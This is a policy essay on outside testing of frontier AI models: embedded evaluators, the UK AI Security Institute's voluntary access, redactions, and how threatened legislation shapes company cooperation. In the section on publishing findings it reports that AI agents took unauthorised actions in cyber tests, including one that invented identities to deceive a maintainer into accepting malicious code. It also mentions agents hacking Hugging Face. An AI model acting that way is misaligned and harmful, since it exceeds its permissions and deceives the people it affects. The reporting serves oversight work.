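| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

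Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. The Apollo terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, unusually bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Transluce must leave internal models out of its public report but will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

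Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

An evaluator with the right to describe what is missing can write "the company removed the evidence for this conclusion". The redaction then becomes news, which gives the company a reason to redact less. The first prominent example suggests that a developer may redact anyway. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

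METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In the report on the exercise earlier that year, METR had said that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

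Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the basis of the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Publicity is a weak lever against such a refusal because few outsiders can judge whether the redactions went further than necessary, and because Anthropic's reason is partly about safety, since a document that helps every developer move faster could be dangerous.

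METR's report was nevertheless uncomfortable reading, and it led some people in the field to call for new regulation. This is decent evidence that Anthropic does not block bad news, but it is not conclusive, because the report also supported Anthropic's own public call for legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Before the agreement began, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little beyond saying so publicly. Gyges also pointed to METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work and no donations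 from AI companies or their staff, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not the one created by social ties.

### Falling short of "employee-like access"

OpenAI's agreements only partly kept its promise, and critics compared the new terms with Altman's phrase "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Transluce, one of the assessors, wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

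Without Altman's promise, the same announcement might have seemed generous. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had given access to credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but he thought the terms plainly fell short of what Altman had pledged. A company that has made two promises can also point to the easier one. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

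OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Because the agreements are short, critics can soon check whether the relationships do deepen. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

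## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by consent

The UK AI Security Institute has ample public money and direct access to ministers, but it has no more legal right than METR or Apollo Research to see an unreleased model.

### Origins and legal position

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers promised there to share their most powerful models with governments for testing, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) recorded.

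The institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. In a letter to MPs, Kyle (2025) said it better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the government had allocated the AI Security Institute £400 million up to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI. The AI Security Institute's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister.

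The institute is a directorate of a government department and has no statute of its own. Kyle was able to rename it in a speech, and a later minister could presumably shrink or redirect it almost as easily. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, such as in a bank or hospital. This exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a web page that republishes parliamentary business. A peer who asked about binding functions that October got much the same answer.

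### What each side gains

By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, all in voluntary collaboration with developers (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

A developer gets a second opinion from government specialists with access to classified knowledge. A company cannot easily check for itself whether its model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, because many of the relevant facts are secret. Testing also gives the developer credibility. When UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, Google cited the institute's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro as part of its defence.

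Early access gives the institute time to warn companies about a model before its general release. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, while withholding it from general release. The law firm Wiggin reported that the institute found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. On 15 April, two ministers relayed this finding to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) and urged them to prepare. If the institute had waited for a general release, companies might have received the warning only when attackers gained access to the model.

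The institute would lose more than a developer if the arrangement ended, because it has no substitute for access to unreleased models. The developer would lose some credibility and the goodwill of one medium-sized country, but it could still turn to METR, Apollo Research or CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, for testing.

The AI Security Institute could still test models that anyone can download, since this requires nobody's permission. It found that two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These tests become more informative as the gap narrows, but an institute limited to them would detect new dangers months late.

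### Publishing unwelcome findings

In 2026 the institute named AI models that had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, although its dependence on goodwill might have led it to keep quiet. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

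In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities, and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute identified no real-world harm.

OpenAI did not retaliate. About five weeks later, it let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model, before release. Anthropic did withhold its next Mythos model, more likely because of a request from the White House than out of resentment, though the timing looks suspicious.

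This is some evidence that the institute can publish an adverse finding and keep its access. The evidence would be stronger if the finding had been more damaging. The institute had switched off the developers' own cyber safeguards and let the agents use the internet, to measure the most they could do. The developers could therefore say that ordinary customers would never see such behaviour, and the institute had to admit that its own experiment had reached real people. A finding that a model is dangerously capable can even make the company look good, and Anthropic had itself advertised Mythos's ability to find flaws in every major operating system. A report that a product already on sale had weak safeguards, and that its developer had declined to fix them, would strain the relationship far more.

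It is also hard to tell how much difference the tests make. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models come into wide use. But developers make these fixes in private and have no duty to report them. The institute's findings cannot have been the original reason Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected users, because the institute was one of those users. The Cabinet Office announced that GPT-6 Astra had been tested, but did not give the results or say what OpenAI did about them.

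### Naming companies that refuse

Publishing refusals needs no access, but the British government has been reluctant to do it.

In May 2024 a committee of MPs reported that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, despite the promise at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Pre-release testing was supposed to be a focus of the institute's work. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee called on the next government to name the companies.

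Ministers were still avoiding the question in January 2026, when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

But ministers do name companies that cooperate when it helps their case. On 8 July, while defending the voluntary system, Narayan told MPs that the institute already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek reported. His examples did not include xAI or Meta, which the MP had asked about in January, but that does not prove that either refused. If the institute routinely published which models it had received and when, readers would not have to guess, and no company could fairly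 complain as long as the list was accurate.

The government gives up most of its leverage when it keeps refusals to allow testing secret. A developer that expects its refusal to stay confidential has little reason to fear publicity, and it still shares the credit for a voluntary system that other companies sustain.

### The withheld model

At the start of September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time the company had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Only selected American organisations could use the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible.

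The Financial Times broke the story, citing people familiar with the matter who said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The government was much milder in public. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, and Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it could also help to keep people safer. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It then mentioned that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra only the week before, which could be read as a hint but hardly as a penalty.

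The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies" and was meant to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). De Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

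On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

The episode is discouraging evidence about reputational pressure. Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid bad press because its share sale was approaching, and the refusal reached the front bench of the House of Commons. Yet access seems to have returned because the US government reversed its position, and nothing on the public record suggests that embarrassment in London influenced either Anthropic or the White House.

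The inequality shows why. Suppose again that cooperation costs a developer $100 million and that a damaging story would cost it $500 million. Now suppose that handing a model to the British raises the chance of an American export ban by 5 percentage points, and that a ban would cost $10 billion. The expected cost of cooperating rises by $500 million, to $600 million. That is more than the story would cost, so the developer refuses even if the story is certain. These figures are invented, but the danger was real, because the administration had already banned exports of the previous generation of Anthropic's models that summer before restoring access.

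The institute therefore depends on the developer being willing to share its model and on the developer's home government being willing to allow this. The institute has some influence over the developer, whose safety researchers may value its work, but almost none over the White House.

### "All eyes, no hands"

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and data, had warned from the beginning that without binding law the government would depend on the goodwill of powerful companies. In February 2024 its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands". He argued that the government could watch for dangers but had not given itself the powers or resources to prevent them, or even to react well afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) added that ministers should not wait "for companies to stop cooperating" before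 they acted.

According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), by July 2026 the organisation had proposed a more detailed remedy: a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when harm came to light. It praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but described its work as disconnected from regulatory action.

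The main argument against compulsion is that it would damage the existing cooperation between testers and developers. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued in September 2024 that the testers' good relationship with industry depended on their being a trusted technical body, and that turning them into a regulator would undermine this. A developer may let its engineers speak freely to outside experts who can only advise, but it would probably send lawyers to meet an inspector who could fine it. Test methods also change quickly, and a law that fixed them in detail would soon be out of date, so the think tank wanted Parliament to leave such details to expert bodies.

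Anthropic's dealings with Parliament give this argument some support. In her December letter refusing to give MPs the unredacted METR report, Pip White also wrote that the company greatly valued its work with the AI Security Institute. Companies may well show a discreet technical body things they would keep from a committee that questions them in public. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, answered the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

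The two positions are closer than they look. The Tony Blair Institute accepted that the country might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI and wanted the testers to share relevant information with regulators. Its model was the National Data Guardian, an independent official who gives guidance on health data while a separate regulator holds the powers. The American nuclear industry's institute had a similar relationship with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The remaining dispute is whether developers would stay candid with testers who could pass findings to a regulator. The nuclear case suggests that cooperation can survive this, although nuclear operators could not avoid their regulator by moving to another country.

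A British power to compel access would also have limits. The obvious penalty for refusal is to keep the model off the British market, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Even if Parliament had passed the Ada Lovelace Institute's whole programme, Britain could not have forced access to that model without threatening Anthropic's other British business over a decision that the White House had requested.

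### The promised law

British ministers have repeatedly raised the prospect of binding rules for frontier developers without passing any.

According to UK Parliament, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs soon after the Bletchley summit that there would be no AI bill in that session. In February 2024 her department set out a case for targeted binding requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose AI. It accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but worried that acting before anyone properly understood the risks would hold back useful technology and produce rules that were hard to adapt. It promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", but gave no date or criteria for deciding this.

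The Labour government elected that July announced that it would place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models (Smakman and Davies, 2024, *New rules?*). According to press reports that summer, the bill would make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run.

No such bill followed. A year later, on 8 July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark still told an MP that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament). The 2026 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the new session, left it unclear whether a bill would come. Asked in May whether voluntary commitments were enough, a minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. In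 a debate on 4 June, a member of the House of Lords quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). On 8 July, Narayan told MPs only that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, a weaker statement than Clark's.

Burnham's arrival as prime minister did not obviously bring a law closer. Before he took office, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him, although Burnham later gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford,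 a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. A developer whose staff have such connections is well placed to judge how serious a minister's threat is.

Four days later the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI, but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 12 October it announced a package of security measures, including legislative changes that Muncaster (2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*) described as "tweaks".

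On a charitable reading of this history, companies may cooperate to avoid a law, and ministers may then hold off because the companies are cooperating. Narayan's evidence in July fits this reading, since he defended the voluntary system by pointing to the access it had produced. If so, the threat of a law is working, and the delay is the companies' reward for cooperating.

For that to be true, a refusal would have to bring the law closer. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office praised their collaboration, and no minister publicly threatened to make testing compulsory. The American request may have made this case unusual, but it was the most visible refusal since 2024, when the government did not legislate either. A developer that has watched ministers under three prime ministers talk about binding rules will probably put a low value on *p*, the chance that its refusal leads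 to them. It will also discount the loss because the Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that a bill would take a year or more to become law, and a developer may release several models in that time.

The institute can still try to raise *p* by telling ministers what it knows. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to Burnham from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham responded by calling for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. Such an agreement would address the problem Mythos 5.1 exposed, because it could bind the governments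 whose permission the institute needs. But it would be slower and less certain than a British law, and a warning about the whole industry gives no single developer a reason to hand over its next model.

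## The threat of legislation: European PVC and paper recycling agreements

British ministers' vague talk of an AI law has given developers little to fear. In the 1990s and 2000s, European officials made more specific threats against the makers of PVC, paper and cars. All three industries responded with voluntary promises, and researchers have studied why they did so and what happened afterwards.

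### What a threatened law can do

*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008), the introduction to a set of European case studies, uses "hierarchy" to mean decisions by legislators and governments that companies have to obey. The "shadow" is the influence these decisions have before anyone makes them. Legislators threaten companies with an unwelcome law unless they change their behaviour, and each company's response depends on how likely the law is to pass and what it would require.

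When the threat is legislation, *L* in the inequality is the cost of living under the law, *p* is the chance of the law if the company refuses, and *q* is the chance of the law even if the company complies. Halfteck (2006) points out in *Legislative Threats* that every threat to legislate contains a promise not to legislate if the companies comply. According to Halfteck, a threat is more credible if the legislator has committed to it beforehand, has a reputation for following through, or feels strongly enough about the issue to act on emotion.

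In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the economists Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator bargaining with one polluting company under the threat of legislation. They found that some agreement always exists that leaves both sides better off, but that the company's effort depends on how likely the law is. Suppose the law would cost a company $1 billion, and a voluntary agreement would prevent it. If the law is 50% likely without an agreement, the company will spend up to $500 million on one. If the law is 10% likely, it will spend at most $100 million. An agreement is therefore poor evidence of a strong threat, because a weak threat can also produce one, though it will be less demanding.

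Some statistical evidence supports the general idea. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* reports that companies released fewer toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation was greater. But the paper measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution.

### Six cases in two industries

Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied how such threats worked in practice by comparing the PVC and paper industries at EU level, in Germany and in the UK. They covered six cases and conducted 46 interviews. PVC is a plastic common in pipes and window frames. Its European producers promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes of PVC waste by 2010. The paper industry promised to recycle 56% of paper, and later raised the target to 66%.

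The study was part of a wider test of whether voluntary rules need government behind them. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesized that the threat of legislation would make companies regulate themselves effectively, that official monitoring would stop them from passing the costs on to the rest of society, and that standards with sanctions would achieve more than public recognition alone. They also expected a company to escape control more easily when the public bodies above it wanted different things.

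The companies made promises because of the threat of legislation. The PVC industry wanted to avoid a law, and the paper industry wanted to stop existing legislation from becoming stricter. Campaign groups put political pressure on the PVC industry but had little influence on the paper industry.

The threat would have been stronger if the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had been united. Its environment department would have preferred legislation, while its enterprise department thought self-regulation desirable. Companies that see such a split have good reason to lower their estimate of *p*. Similarly, a technology ministry that wants investment may undercut a security ministry that wants AI testing.

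Control weakened after the industries made their promises. The Commission did not monitor them strictly, penalise failure or formally endorse the agreements. Héritier and Eckert concluded that companies need at least a weak threat of government action while they carry out a promise, and that monitoring by campaign groups is not enough.

According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, the PVC agreement was ineffective without the threat of legislation, whereas strong market incentives made up for the lack of control in the paper industry. Paper mills can use recovered paper as a raw material, so recycling helped supply their factories, while PVC producers had no comparable reward.

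That verdict came two years before the PVC deadline and now looks too harsh. The industry later reported recycling about 260,000 tonnes in 2010, well above its target. Weak control evidently did not make the agreement fail, although the industry had chosen a target it thought it could reach. With only two industries to compare, it is also hard to separate the effect of market incentives from the other differences between paper and plastic.

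The comparison still helps predict which promises frontier developers will keep without supervision. A developer has commercial reasons to make its models follow instructions, much as a paper mill has commercial reasons to collect waste paper. It has fewer commercial reasons to delay a launch so that a government institute can look for weapons risks, so the threat of legislation would have to stay in place longer to secure such delays.

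### Leaving the work to others

Unlike a fine, a new law usually applies to the whole industry, not just the company that broke the rule. This makes legislation a weaker threat against any single company than it appears.

In a hypothetical industry of ten companies, the law would cost each company $1 billion, and complying voluntarily would cost each $100 million. The law has a 60% chance of passing if all ten refuse and a 10% chance if all ten comply. Compliance by the whole industry therefore saves each company an expected $500 million, or $400 million after the cost of complying.

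If each refusal adds equally to the risk, a company that expects the other nine to comply will calculate that its own refusal raises the chance of the law from 10% to 15%. For this company, *p* − *q* is only 5 percentage points. Complying would save it $50 million in expected losses but cost $100 million, so it refuses. If the other nine reason the same way, the chance of the law returns to 60%, although all ten companies wanted to avoid it.

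Economists call this free-riding. Segerson and Miceli found that it can make an agreement less likely when several companies are involved. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that it need not wreck the agreement altogether. Their simplest example has two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit on both companies if they do not get there voluntarily. If both take part, each cuts 2 units. If only one does, it has to cut all 4. Their profits are:

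| | Company B takes part | Company B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A takes part** | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **Company A does not** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | Both pay the tax and earn $64 |

If A takes part, B earns more by staying out ($100) than by joining ($96). But if A stays out, B would rather do all the work and earn $84 than pay the tax and earn $64. In the stable result, one company meets the whole target while the other does nothing. The regulator gets its cut in pollution, but at a higher total cost than if the companies had shared the work.

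A free-rider does less damage here than in the ten-company industry because the target is fixed and the penalty automatic, so the last willing company knows that its own refusal will bring the tax. That certainty may not be enough if the target is harder to meet. When Dawson and Segerson lowered the limit to 12 units, a company doing all the work earned no more than it would under the tax, and mutual refusal also became a stable result.

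This remedy works only if one company can do another's share. A tonne of pollution avoided at one factory makes up for a tonne released at another, but one developer's thorough testing doesn't make a rival's untested model safer. A voluntary AI scheme with one free-rider may therefore leave out the company that most needs examining.

There are fewer frontier developers than firms in most industries. This helps because one prominent refusal could change legislators' minds, which gives each developer more influence over *p* than a small plastics manufacturer had. But a law prompted by one developer's refusal would still punish those that cooperated.

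### Signing and then performing

The threat of legislation weakens over time even when there is only one company. Before an agreement, officials are considering a proposal, and the company's refusal would probably revive or accelerate it. Afterwards they turn to other problems, and if the company breaks its promise, the only consequence is that the legislative process starts again.

Suppose a law would cost a company $1 billion and has a 60% chance of passing if the company refuses to sign, but 10% if it signs. Signing costs little and is worthwhile. Two years later, the company has to spend $100 million to do what it promised. If legislators have lost interest, breaking the promise might raise the chance of the law from 10% to 17%, an expected loss of only $70 million. A company that cares only about money will sign and then break its promise.

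In *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant models agreements that no court can enforce. In the model, these agreements improve on legislation when lobbying of the legislature is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator heavily discounts future costs and benefits. Lobbying matters because it may block or weaken the alternative law. The second condition may not hold for AI, since a developer racing to release its next model may care very little about a law several years away.

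Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a law as the result of a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby. Agreements still improve welfare in that model. However, a developer may prefer to pay for lobbyists if they can reduce *p* for less than compliance would cost.

### The carmakers' promise

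European carmakers' promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions shows the threat of legislation at its strongest and then at its weakest. Milor (2025) reconstructed the negotiations in *Beyond Voluntary* from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which included papers from the industry's European association. In 1997 the association offered to cut average emissions from new cars to 9.5% below their 1995 level. The Commission dismissed this as business as usual, and governments set a deadline of March 1998 for a deal.

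On 18 February 1998, at a workshop in Strasbourg, the Commission showed the companies its first ideas for a law, which included financial penalties for models that used a lot of fuel and bans on selling them. It also told the companies the weakest target it would accept, 140 grams per kilometre. Less than three weeks later the association offered exactly that, a 25% cut by 2008. The companies also feared what the European Parliament might add to a law, because it favoured a target of 90 grams.

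But the officials who controlled the threat used it for their own aims. The Commission's industry department used Parliament's stricter position to frighten the companies, while privately offering from the start to reconsider the 120-gram target that environment ministers wanted. If an AI testing institute relies on a ministry's threats, the ministry could likewise settle for less than the institute thinks is safe.

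The carmakers missed their target. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) puts their average at 152.3 grams in 2008. The average had been 186.5 grams in 1995, so they had made about three-quarters of the promised cut.

The yearly figures fit the idea that the threat faded. Average emissions fell by 8.5 grams between 2000 and 2004, but by only one gram over the next two years. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate, and emissions then fell by 7.4 grams between 2006 and 2008. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributed new fuel-saving models partly to the coming law, but also to record oil prices and new car taxes. The financial crisis probably affected sales in 2008 too, so the fall cannot be attributed to the law alone.

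The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the promise with a binding average of 130 grams. Legislators had carried out their threat, but the rule took full effect only in 2015, which gave the companies seven years beyond the deadline they had missed.

### Making a threat last

A threat of legislation is more likely to last after companies sign an agreement if legislators have already drafted the law. In 1999 PSA believed the texts for a carbon dioxide law were ready and the EU would adopt them exceptionally quickly if the industry acted in bad faith. Campaigners complained that the Commission had not even prepared a proposal, and events suggest they were closer to the truth. A published draft would have shown whether a law was ready and given each company a figure for *L*.

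The threat also needs a date. The March 1998 deadline made the carmakers focus, but the next serious one was ten years away. The industry had already reached the interim goal for 2003, 165–170 grams, in 2000, so that goal did not help anyone foresee the later failure. Frontier developers would need much more frequent review dates.

Someone must then be able to check whether the companies have kept their promises. Bryden et al.'s (2012) review of voluntary agreements recommended ambitious, clearly defined targets and robust monitoring, ideally with independent verification. It also noted that some of the most effective agreements are hardly voluntary, because refusing to join or failing to comply has substantial consequences. The carmakers had a measurable target, but their association gave the Commission only an average for all its members, which protected free-riders from both regulators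 and customers. German manufacturers had insisted on collective monitoring because they feared that figures for each company would identify "black sheep".

An AI testing institute could set a target, such as access to models four weeks before release, and monitor compliance itself, but it would need a legislature to supply the draft law and the deadline.

Halfteck proposed something close to this combination, a temporary law that legislators pass in advance but that takes effect later, and only under stated conditions. Applied to AI, such a law might make pre-release testing compulsory for any developer that had declined to do it voluntarily. Each developer would then control its own risk of compulsion, which would remove most of the reason to free-ride, and the threat would not depend on ministers staying interested. Halfteck also preferred a law on democratic grounds, because informal threats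 let a few politicians extract changes that might never win a majority or survive a court's review. But such a law needs a majority before anyone has refused, and governments often turn to threats because they cannot get one.

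## The threat of legislation in the United States: from a vetoed bill to state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed the kind of bill that British ministers have only talked about, but the governor vetoed it. Within two years California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a milder law. Frontier developers had time to respond to each bill before it became law, and their visible response was mostly to seek changes to the bills.

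### A strict bill and a veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required yearly outside compliance audits from 2026 and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

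The maximum fines would have depended on the price of the computing power used to train the model. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have led to a fine of up to 10% of that price, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, and a blocked release would probably have cost a frontier developer more than either fine.

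OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in a letter to the legislature that it would hamper the industry's growth. Anthropic eventually backed it. On 15 August Wiener amended the bill on the industry's advice, removing a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

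Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The state's chamber of commerce thanked him, saying the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

But Newsom also wrote that "California will not abandon its responsibility", and that the state might well need its own rules if Congress did not act. He had already enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The veto weakened the threat of legislation but did not end it, because both chambers had shown they had the votes and the governor had publicly committed to some kind of law,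 which Halfteck counts among the things that make such a threat credible.

### Three milder laws

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53, which follows that approach, exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety rules and then requires it to follow them. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models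 it uses internally. The law bans misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 required annual audits, banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

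The amendments removed the audits, the release ban and the whistleblower protections, and cut the fines by 90%, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But they also created an office in the state's financial regulator with broad power to make rules. That office can add reporting duties without a new vote by the legislature, which makes it a more immediate threat than another bill.

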